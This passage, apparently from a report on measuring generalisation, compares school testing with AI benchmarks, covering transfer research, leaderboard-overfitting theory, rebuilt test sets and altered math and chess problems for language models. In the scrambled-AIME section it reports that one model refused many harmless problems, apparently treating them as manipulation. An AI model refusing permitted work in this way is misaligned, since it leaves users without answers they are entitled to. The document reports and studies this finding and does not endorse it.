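High-stakes testing has also produced gains on tests that nobody prepared for. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, made every state test its pupils annually and act against schools that failed to improve. Some states already had such a system, so the law changed less for them. In 2011, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob, who also wrote the Chicago study, used those states as a comparison group. They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP by 0.23 standard deviations. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, mainly among low-achieving groups, but none in fourth-grade reading. The Fordham Institute's *Fewer Children Left Behind* (2019) describes a similar national pattern, with larger gains since the 1990s in mathematics than in reading, though trends alone can't show what caused them.

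David Deming and colleagues (2016) followed Texas pupils into adulthood. During the 1990s Texas kept raising the pass rate high schools needed to avoid a "Low-Performing" rating, so the same school might be safe one year and at risk the next. Pupils whose school was at risk scored higher on the state test. They were also more likely to complete a four-year degree, and at 25 they earned about 1% more. Familiarity with the test alone seems unlikely to explain these later gains.

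Schools that were safe from the lowest rating but had a chance of a higher one responded differently to the pressure. They put more of their low-scoring pupils into special education, which kept those pupils' results out of the school's rating. The pupils later had less education and lower earnings. Preparing pupils for the test also raised a school's rating, but it helped the pupils too.

Klein and colleagues found much larger gains on this same Texas test than on NAEP. One programme can therefore produce both inflated scores and real benefits. The second-test method measures how much of a gain carries over, which can be more than zero.

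### Lasting learning and performance in practice

Taking a test can be a good way to learn. In an experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006), students read a short passage and then either read it again or wrote down what they could remember. Five minutes later, those who had reread the passage recalled more of it (81% against 75%), but after a week, those who had tested themselves recalled more (56% against 42%).

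Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard (2018) asked whether this benefit extends to questions that differ from the practice questions. They combined 192 results from 122 experiments and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations on such questions. Transfer was strongest when the later test changed the question format or asked students to apply or draw inferences from what they had practised. It was weak or absent for material that students had read in the same session but never practised recalling. Most of this transfer was to closely related tasks, but it shows that practising for tests doesn't have to produce narrow learning.

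The students who reread the passage illustrate a distinction that Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork drew in a 2015 review. They define performance as what people can do during practice or immediately after it, and learning as a lasting change that supports later recall and transfer. One can rise while the other falls. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor (2007) taught students to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. One group practised one solid at a time, and the other did the problems in mixed order. During practice, the first group got 89% right and the mixed group 60%. On a test a week later, the first group got 20% and the mixed group 63%.

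When all the problems in a set are of one type, students can apply the formula they just learned without asking whether it fits. Mixed practice also trains them to choose the right formula. A teacher who compared the two methods by scores during practice, as developers compare training methods by benchmark scores, would have chosen single-type sets, the less effective method.

### How far people carry what they learn

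Psychologists have argued for a century about how often people transfer what they learn, partly because they meant different things by "far". Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed in 2002 that one should describe the distance along several dimensions. Six of them concern the context. For a pupil who has learned percentages in a mathematics lesson, they might look like this:

| Dimension | A near test | A far test |
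|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Interest on savings, in mathematics | Concentrations in chemistry |
| Physical setting | The same classroom | A shop |
| Time | The same day | Years later |
| Purpose | An exam | Choosing a loan |
| Social setting | Working alone | Negotiating with others |
| Format | A similar written question | A spoken question or a practical task |

The remaining dimensions concern what the person has to transfer. The skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. The test may measure improvement in speed, accuracy or approach. The person may only have to carry out a method, or may also have to remember it and recognise that it applies.

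Recognising that a familiar idea applies to a new problem is often the hardest part of using it, as Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed in the early 1980s. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people found it unaided, compared with about 30% of those who had first read a story about a general who split up his army to attack a fortress along several roads. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about 75% found the solution.

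A benchmark usually gives such hints for free, since a problem that comes in a set of geometry problems obviously calls for geometry.

### Right answers from wrong rules

Education researchers have also found pupils who scored well without understanding the material. The best-known is Benny, a twelve-year-old whom Stanley Erlwanger described in 1973. Benny's school used individual worksheets and short tests, and pupils moved on after scoring about 80%. Benny was making better progress than most of his class. He told Erlwanger that he turned fractions into decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and putting in a decimal point. He therefore wrote 2/10 as 1.2, and thought that 4/11 and 11/4 were both 1.5.

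Benny also counted the digits after the decimal points to decide where the point belonged in an answer. This gave him the correct result for 0.3 × 0.4, which is 0.12, but he applied the same rule to addition and wrote 0.3 + 0.4 as 0.07. When his answer didn't match the key, he adjusted it until it did. He had come to see mathematics as arbitrary rules that somebody had invented, and his own task as finding the answer on the key. Erlwanger discovered these shortcuts by asking Benny to explain his reasoning, which the programme's tests never required him to do.

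University students can have a similar gap. In 1992 David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test about motion that requires no calculation. Its wrong options are common beginner beliefs. When asked which exerts the greater force when a heavy truck hits a small car, many students choose the truck, even though they can recite Newton's third law, by which the forces are equal, and use it in exercises.

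Eric Mazur gave the test to his physics students at Harvard and was surprised at how badly they did. He later put two questions about electric circuits on one exam. Many students could calculate the currents in a complicated circuit but couldn't say which bulbs in a much simpler one would brighten when a switch closed.

Solving more exercises doesn't seem to fix this. Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak (2002) tested 27 Korean students who had each solved about 300 to 2,900 physics problems. The students still had many of the usual misconceptions, and those who had solved more problems understood the concepts little better. This is the closest parallel in education to Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice, though the sample is tiny.

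A different kind of teaching does help. Richard Hake (1998) collected results from 62 courses with more than 6,000 students. In traditional lecture courses, students closed on average 23% of the gap between their initial score and a perfect one. In courses where students regularly worked on and discussed conceptual questions, they closed 48%. Teachers volunteered their results, so the difference may be somewhat overstated, but it is large enough to suggest that how broadly students learn depends on how they practise.

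### How far the comparison with AI holds

The second-test method works for AI as well as for schools because it doesn't depend on how the learner's mind works. A benchmark samples a larger domain, and a developer who can predict the sample can prepare for it. Texas wrote new questions for its test every year, yet scores on it still rose far more than scores on NAEP. A developer could inflate a benchmark score in the same way, by training on the test task. Results from the 1991 district suggest that held-out items may not reveal this inflation, because pupils there did as well on the parallel form as on the official test.

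Other parts of the comparison fail. The school day has a fixed length, so an hour of test practice takes an hour from something else, and much of the harm in schools comes from what teachers leave out. A developer can train one model on thousands of subjects at once and buy more computing power to add another. Training on one task may still damage a model's performance on others, but omitting subjects is less of a problem. Training towards enough different tests might come close to teaching the whole domain.

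A model may also see millions of practice problems, while a diligent physics student solves a few thousand. A teacher can reasonably assume that a student who solves an unfamiliar problem worked it out. But a model may have practised on a nearly identical one, so researchers have to check whether the problem is new to it.

Some explanations of students' high or low scores hardly apply to AI models. A model doesn't get discouraged towards the end of a reading test, and its weights don't change during a week without training. Researchers can also copy a model and train only one of the copies, which gives a cleaner comparison than Jacob's between Chicago and other cities.

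Models can make different errors from people, and this difference affects the choice of a second test more than any other. Tests for people can be short because human abilities tend to come in a familiar order. An examiner who sees a pupil solve quadratic equations doesn't check whether she can count. The Force Concept Inventory similarly relies on people tending to make the same mistakes, which it uses as its wrong options. A model may not make those mistakes, and may make others that no examiner has thought to test for. It could pass the inventory and still fail a question that any physics student would find trivial.

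## Statistical theory and re-created test sets

When pupils in the 1991 district took a parallel form of the official test, their scores barely changed. Statistical theory can estimate how much an AI model's score should change on a parallel test. If a benchmark's items are a random sample from a much larger pool, the theory bounds the gap between the model's accuracy on the sample and its accuracy on the whole pool. Researchers have also rebuilt several well-known benchmarks, and some of the gaps between scores on the original and rebuilt versions were much larger than chance would explain.

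### The error bound for a held-out test

Suppose a model answers n items drawn independently from the pool. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the probability of its measured accuracy missing its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). This holds for any model, however it works. With k models, the probability that at least one score misses by more than ε is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from this combined bound. To find the margin that holds for all k models at once, except with probability d, one sets the bound equal to d and solves for ε:

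2k · exp(−2ε²n) = d

2ε²n = ln(2k/d)

ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

With d = 0.05, the margins are:

| Models tested | 500 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 10.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | 13.2 points | 3.0 points |

The formula uses the logarithm of the number of models, so testing a thousand times as many widens the margin only a little. The number of items matters more, and halving the margin takes four times as many items. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) sees little cause for concern about models designed without looking at the test, because machine learning test sets typically have at least ten thousand items. However, SWE-bench Verified has only 500. In the earlier example, the best of twenty equally good versions scored four points too high by luck, which is well within the 8.2-point margin that the formula gives for twenty models and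 500 items.

The bound assumes that developers fixed all k models before seeing any scores, and that the items that matter later come from the same pool as the test items.

### When developers see the scores

Developers usually violate the assumption that the models are fixed in advance, because they look at one model's score before designing the next. The list of k models then depends on the particular items in the test, so Hoeffding's bound no longer applies.

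In an extreme case, a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and somebody submits 1,000 lists of random answers without reading the questions. Each list scores close to 50%, typically within half a point. She then reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so that nearly all her lists are slightly better than chance on this test. If she then answers each question the way most of the lists do, her combined list should score about 60%. With 10,000 lists instead of 1,000, it should score about 79%. On new questions she would score about 50%, because she has learned only which answers tend to be right on this test.

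Blum and Hardt ran an attack of this general kind on a leaderboard like those of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, and the scores quickly became unreliable. The error of such a leaderboard can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

An organiser can make published scores less precise so that they reveal less about the test set, but the benefit is limited. Keeping the scores of all k models accurate in the worst case still requires the number of test items to grow in proportion to √k. If the models were all fixed before any scores were published, growth in proportion to log k would be enough. Going from a thousand models to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

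Blum and Hardt got round this by asking for less. A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best model so far, and their Ladder algorithm publishes little else:

1. The organiser chooses a margin, such as one percentage point.
2. When a new submission beats the best published score by more than the margin, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best score again.

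The random lists would now be nearly useless to the attacker, since almost all of them would get the same reply. With a margin of one point, the published score can rise at most about a hundred times, however many models people submit. This leaves relatively few possible histories of feedback, and so relatively few models that anyone could have designed in response to them. Blum and Hardt count these models and apply the combined bound to all of them. The error is then at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Because of the cube root, halving the error takes roughly eight times as many items, compared with four times as many for models fixed in advance.

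When run on the submissions to a real Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own method. One weakness is that participants can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder's guarantee requires then grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Few benchmarks use the Ladder, but researchers may behave as if theirs did. If they ignore small differences and build only on clear improvements over the best earlier model, they get about as much information from the test as they would under the Ladder. This is a popular explanation for why heavily used benchmarks have stayed more reliable than the worst case suggests.

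### Several scores at once, and tuning on the test

Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, doubt that this explanation covers language models, because language-model benchmarks often report separate scores for many tasks. A model with a mediocre average may still be the best choice for someone who mainly needs translation. If users can weight the tasks as they like, many more submissions count as the best under some weighting, and each one reveals more about the test. For any fixed number of tasks, the number of items needed still grows with log k. But once the number of tasks exceeds a constant multiple of log k, the number of items needed grows with √k again, and the Ladder loses its advantage.

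They also attacked four real language model benchmarks. Each submission was a "router" that sent every prompt to one of two existing models according to a random rule. After up to 32,768 submissions, they combined the promising routers by majority vote. In one version of the attack, the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it showed a router's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

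With task scores, the final router beat every genuine model on the reused items but not on the held-out items in an average of 95% of trials across the four benchmarks. With only overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. The final router never came first on the held-out items.

Nobody develops language models this way, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) studies something closer to everyday practice. Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly each example changes the weights. The textbook method is to choose them using a separate validation set, but some developers use the test set.

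Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on two image benchmarks and three language benchmarks. For each model design, they repeatedly tried 30 random combinations of settings, then compared the combination that did best on the validation set with the one that did best on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the test score by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a much smaller benchmark for recognising paraphrases. On CIFAR-10, both methods chose the same settings about half the time. The designs ranked in the same order with both methods on three of the five benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places.

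These results are more reassuring about selection than about feedback. Random search doesn't use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so it is closer to the case of models fixed in advance, which the ordinary bound covers. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they measured a single search, while many research groups may reuse a benchmark for years. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches that use a validation set to choose settings. In such searches, a later choice can score better on the validation set than an earlier one but do worse on new data. In about 60% of the searches, this did not happen.

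All of these results, including the theory, concern test items drawn from the same pool. A model that scores 80% on a test of 10,000 Python bugs should score close to 80% on further bugs from the same source, but the bound doesn't cover how well the model would handle a customer's vague complaint. Measuring that requires collecting different items and testing models on them.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

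In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to create new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets that matched the originals. Researchers had tested models on the same images for almost a decade, and the team wanted to see whether the models had become fitted to those particular images. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same large collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they took images uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals, paid online workers to check the labels, and kept 10,000.

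Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Benchmark and model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (the 2012 winner) | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the error rates on the two tests into three parts:

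old test − new test = (old test − old pool) + (old pool − new pool) + (new pool − new test)

The drop has three parts. The first grows if researchers have overused the old test. The second is distribution shift, which arises if the new images differ systematically from the old ones despite the care taken to match them. The third is sampling luck in the new test, which for 10,000 images is about one point either way, far too small to explain the drop.

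Either overuse of the original test or a shift in the data could explain a single model's drop in accuracy, but comparing many models can help distinguish the two. Researchers developed later models after more rounds of experiments on the same test. If those rounds had mostly fitted models to its particular images, accuracy on the new images would have levelled off while accuracy on the old ones kept rising. Instead, each extra point on the original test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. ImageNet's top model fell to third, behind models with almost the same accuracy.

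In another experiment, Recht and colleagues showed how easily a shift can arise. Workers in the labelling task saw a grid of pictures and selected those that showed a given object, such as a bow tie. The researchers built three test sets from the same Flickr pool, varying how often workers had selected the images. The models averaged 2.1 points above their original accuracy on the most frequently selected images, 3.2 points below it on a set with intermediate selection rates, and 11.8 points below it on the set meant to match the original selection rates. All three sets contained correctly labelled pictures, but the choice between them changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few networks tuned to match it.

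The drop is puzzling because workers had selected the matched images about as often as the originals (73% of the time against 71%). In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues proposed that the matched images were harder than their measured selection rates suggested. Only about ten workers judged each new image, so its measured rate was partly luck. If seven out of ten workers select a picture from a pool of mostly poor pictures, its true rate is probably below 70%. After correcting for this, they could explain all but about 3.6 points of the drop.

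Even so, Recht and colleagues could not rule out that overuse of the original test set had caused about the same drop in every model's accuracy on the new one, which would leave the models' ranking and the trend unchanged. To test for that, they would have needed new items that certainly came from the same pool as the originals.

### Kaggle competitions and SQuAD

Kaggle competitions provide such items, because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their score on the public part after each submission, and the private part decides the winner at the end. If the split is random, a gap between the two scores can't come from a shift. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compares the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

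In 33 of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, private scores rose in step with public ones. The exception had a faulty split. Among the top tenth of submissions, which competitors had presumably adapted most to the public part, public and private scores differed by about one point in two of the four largest competitions, and in one of these the private score was higher. Statistical tests found more gaps than chance would produce, but very large test sets make even tiny gaps detectable. The larger gaps came from competitions with special problems. One had a public test of just 90 items, and another used test data recorded from only seven people.

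*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes how these results surprised people who had expected widespread overfitting. Kaggle limits how often competitors can submit, so it may show less overfitting than a benchmark without limits. But Roelofs and colleagues question whether such limits are needed, and suggest that distribution shift may be the more pressing problem.

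In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of overusing a test set from the effect of a shift in the data. They studied SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out words from it. Its F1 score measures how much those words overlap with the answers people gave. Miller and colleagues followed the original procedure to write questions about new Wikipedia paragraphs, then did the same with newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They tested more than 100 models submitted over several years.

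On the new Wikipedia questions, scores differed from the originals by only 1.5 points on average. The other texts were harder for the models, though hardly for people:

| Source of the text | Average drop for models | Average drop for people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 points | 0.1 points |
| Reddit | 14.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 points | 3.0 points |

The procedure was the same each time, so the differences between these drops come from the texts. The people tested were the researchers themselves, who had practised on 500 examples, which makes the comparison demanding. Still, the skill the models had learned was plainly more closely tied to Wikipedia than human reading is. Improvements did carry over, since each extra point on the original test went with 1.0 to 1.4 extra points on the three other kinds of text.

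Researchers have several explanations for why overusing test sets did so little harm. One is that people tend to build only on clear improvements. Another is that models of the same kind make many of the same mistakes, so the answers from a thousand models vary far less than a thousand random lists of answers.

Language model benchmark scores could still be inflated. The image models mostly learned from a fixed training set that came with the benchmark, so their developers competed through better designs. A language model's developer also chooses the training data. If the data include a lot of practice on the test task, newly written items will be easier for the model too, as happened in Texas, and a re-created test may show no drop in scores.

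### The line between original and shifted accuracy

In these studies, a model's accuracy on the original test predicted its accuracy on the new one remarkably well. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of how this could happen. They assume that each model has a skill s and that the difficulty of test items follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that a model gets an item right depends on how far its skill exceeds the item's difficulty. Its accuracy is then

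accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. A new test changes μ and σ but leaves each model's skill alone. If one plots accuracies on a scale that undoes Φ, called the probit scale, the old and new results for all the models therefore lie on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + v

For example, suppose u is 1 and v is −0.4, which means the new items are harder by a constant amount. A model with 60% on the old test drops to 44%, one with 80% drops to 67%, and one with 95% drops to 89%. Better models lose fewer points even though the shift is the same for every model. The smaller drops of later models on CIFAR-10 are therefore a little less impressive, since harder images alone could explain part of the pattern. But heavy overfitting would have put the later models below the line, and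 Recht and colleagues did not see this. They offer the statistical model only as an illustration of how a line could arise.

John Miller and other colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that the pattern is common. They tested hundreds of models on a range of image tasks, such as classifying land use in satellite photographs and identifying animals in wildlife camera pictures, and found a nearly linear relation on the probit scale between accuracy on the original and shifted tests. The relation largely held across model designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. For such shifts, a developer who improves the benchmark score can expect the score on the shifted test to rise too, though it may remain much lower.

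Researchers can also use the line to test whether a model handles shift unusually well. Rohan Taori and colleagues (2020) defined effective robustness as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its ordinary score. If the line predicts 67% for a model and it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 5 points. They tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques meant to make models robust produced little or no effective robustness to naturally occurring shifts. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped.

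CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the most striking exception to the line. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. It matched a standard ImageNet model's accuracy of 76.2% on the original test, but on sketches of the same objects it scored 60%, compared with 25% for the standard model. OpenAI's researchers then fitted a classifier to CLIP's output using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy on a set of shifted tests fell slightly. CLIP is one model and this is one method of adapting it, but the result shows that a gain from training towards a benchmark can fail to carry over to other tests, even when gains from better designs do.

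Other exceptions depend on the type of shift in the data. *Accuracy on the Line* reports a much weaker relation between ordinary and shifted scores for some kinds of artificial image noise, and for tumour detection in tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Damien Teney and colleagues later found real datasets on which the relation reverses, so the model with the best ordinary score does worse than others on the shifted data.

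### Equal scores and different rules

Models that score equally on an ordinary test can also differ in how well they handle new kinds of data. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification, because the training data and the test together don't determine which of many possible rules a model learns. They trained 50 copies of an ImageNet network that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test, but varied far more on some altered images, such as pixelated ones. Networks trained to detect eye disease likewise did about equally well on ordinary test photographs, but varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

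In another case, some of the copies had clearly learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another by checking for shared words. This task is called natural language inference. "The manager thanked the cleaner in the hall" implies "The manager thanked the cleaner", but not "The cleaner thanked the manager". In standard training sets, when two sentences share most of their words, one usually does follow from the other, so a model can get many answers right with this shortcut. In 2019, Tom McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from pairs for which the shortcut fails.

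They then trained 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On HANS pairs that swap the two people, as in the example about the cleaner, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. A developer who saw only the ordinary scores would have had no reason to prefer one copy over another.

### Whether success on one shifted test predicts success on others

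One remedy is to add a shifted test such as HANS and choose the model that does best on it. This works only if a high score there indicates that the model has learned a better rule in general, and not just avoided one shortcut. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined this with seven language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from one of two natural language inference datasets, then tested it on seven other datasets for the same task.

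Most models did well on some of the shifted tests and badly on others. After training on the dataset SNLI, the largest models of the two families had these accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

| Test | OPT, 30 billion weights | OLMo2, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same dataset as training) | 96% | 98% |
| MNLI | 86% | 84% |
| SciTail (school science) | 77% | 61% |
| HANS (misleading shared words) | 59% | 67% |
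| PAWS (reordered words) | 50% | 70% |

A researcher who used only SciTail would conclude that OPT generalises better, and one who used only PAWS would conclude the opposite.

Boglioni and colleagues also examined whether a model's accuracy on two shifted tests rises together during training. It probably does to some extent, because a model that gets better at the trained dataset tends to get better at everything similar. To control for this, they tested each model at many points during fine-tuning and predicted its accuracy on every shifted test from its accuracy on the trained dataset at that point. They then correlated the prediction errors between tests. A positive correlation between HANS and PAWS, for example, would mean that when a model did better than expected on one, it tended to do better than expected on the other.

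The correlations between tests showed no consistent pattern. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

This is compatible with the straight lines that Recht and colleagues found, because Boglioni and colleagues removed the part of accuracy under shift that ordinary accuracy predicts. What remains seems to depend on the particular model and test. Some of the inconsistency may also be noise, since several models scored close to chance on several tests, which left little real variation to correlate. The study covers only one task, with models trained on very few examples, and its checks for test items in the models' pre-training data were mostly inconclusive. Its advice is still sound that anyone who claims a language model generalises should test it under several different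 shifts, because a good result under one may not extend to another.

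## Altered, newly written and unsolved problems

If a score reflects a skill, it should survive any change to the problems that leaves the required skill the same. A tester can alter a benchmark's items, write new ones of the same kind, or turn to problems that nobody has solved yet. A school arithmetic problem shows what an alteration can look like:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 190 |
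| New numbers | Oliver picks 31 kiwis on Friday, 45 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 138 |
| Irrelevant remark | As in the original, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. | 190 |

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a problem like the last one. Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

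### School arithmetic in 2024

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 school problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models solved over 95% of its test problems, and many researchers suspected that the problems had leaked into the training data.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the old one by number of steps and size of answer. To check the match, they showed people four old problems and one new one. People picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

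Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Models with a larger gap also tended to assign a higher probability to the GSM8K test items, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. Yet these models had also learned arithmetic. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Among Mistral's models, only the largest showed no gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept the test items out of only that model's training data. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

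Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, though for GPT-4o the drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues see a sign of fragile reasoning in the gap of 12 to 15 points in accuracy between a model's best and worst set of 100 questions, but luck could produce a gap this large. A model with a steady 80% chance on every question would show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 such sets. A more telling result is that 21 of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on a typical altered set.

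Adding irrelevant remarks to the questions lowered every model's accuracy, in one case by more than 65%. Most models did no better when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question without the remark. These models are all more than two years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Scrambled competition problems

The leading recent models cope better with altered text. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) takes problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary school pupils, and alters the text in 13 ways while keeping the numbers, the logic and the answer. One alteration reverses the word order, another replaces words with their opposites and supplies a glossary, and a third mixes two problems together word by word. Where an alteration needs decoding, the prompt explains how to undo it.

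Averaged over the 13 alterations, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by up to 54% for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters flagged the garbled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. The refusals matter to users, but they don't show that the model is weak at mathematics.

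The other losses are also hard to interpret, because the model has to decode the text before it can start on the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one year's problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so Gemini failed about a third of the problems because it had trouble reading them. Language models process text in chunks that often span several letters, and scrambling the letters breaks up the chunks they know from training. For somebody who wants mathematics done, this is the kind of superficial obstacle Firestone warned about. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model hit a length limit, so a model that used many words to decode the text had fewer left to solve the problem.

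To remove decoding from the test, the researchers put several unaltered problems into one prompt and scored only the answer to the last. All five open-weight models did worse on a problem when they had solved others before it. In some of the models, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems. These models therefore have a reasoning weakness that their ordinary AIME scores don't show, because people normally test them on one problem at a time.

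GPT-5.4's small drop doesn't rule out memorised answers. Once a model has decoded the text, it has the original AIME problem and can recall the answer if it has seen it before. The alterations test whether a model can cope with unusual presentation. Testing for memorised answers requires new numbers or new problems.

### Chess positions at three degrees of unfamiliarity

Outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training, so they can't easily tell how new a problem is to it. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, estimated this from records of master games. They collected 500 opening positions that each appeared at least 1,000 times in those records. They made 500 less familiar positions by playing ten random moves for each side, and 500 very strange ones by placing pieces at random. They asked models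 for the best move in each position.

The share of illegal moves is the most informative result, because the rules are the same in every position. With the least reasoning that each model's settings allowed, the shares were:

| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Common in master games | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| After ten random moves by each side | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6% | 72.0% |

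Unfamiliarity may not explain all of the steep decline, because the positions also differ in other ways. The player to move is in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check must end the check immediately, so most other moves are illegal. Positions in check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. Claude's figure also includes many answers cut off by a length limit, and is 54.3% without them.

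Unfamiliarity still seems to matter. In positions without check, GPT-4o's share of illegal moves rose from 33% in positions reached by random moves to 52% on random boards. Pleiss and colleagues didn't test people on these positions, but they cite an experiment in which both expert and novice chess players made errors less than 1% of the time when detecting a double check, even in an unfamiliar notation. People who know the rules apparently slow down on an unfamiliar board but still follow them.

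Models also do better when they reason for longer. When Pleiss and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate, its illegal moves fell from 65% to 12% on random boards and from 21% to none in the middle group. They emphasise that each additional 1,000 tokens (chunks of text) brought a smaller relative improvement on unfamiliar boards than on familiar ones, and suspect that reasoning mainly helps models use what they already know. But the fall from 65% to 12% suggests that GPT-5 could usually apply the rules to a board unlike any in its training data if it worked through them, though probably less reliably than a person who knows the rules. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

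### Harder problems and faulty tests

A drop in accuracy shows that a model lacks a skill only if the altered problem is no harder than the original. Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened some problems. In one, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. If the rate falls again to 30 cents after 25 minutes, the hour costs $24. Adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 reduces that to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause. But occasional slips are enough to explain the drop, because a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve about 90% of two-step problems and 81% of four-step problems.

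Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster as the number of clauses grew, which a constant error rate wouldn't explain. They concede, however, that one clause may add more than one step.

Nearly every sentence in a school problem matters, so a pupil who read the remark about small kiwis might reasonably wonder whether the small ones count. Finding out how much of the models' drop is peculiar to models would require giving both versions to people. Zhang and colleagues did such a check for GSM1k, which makes the smaller drops they found easier to interpret.

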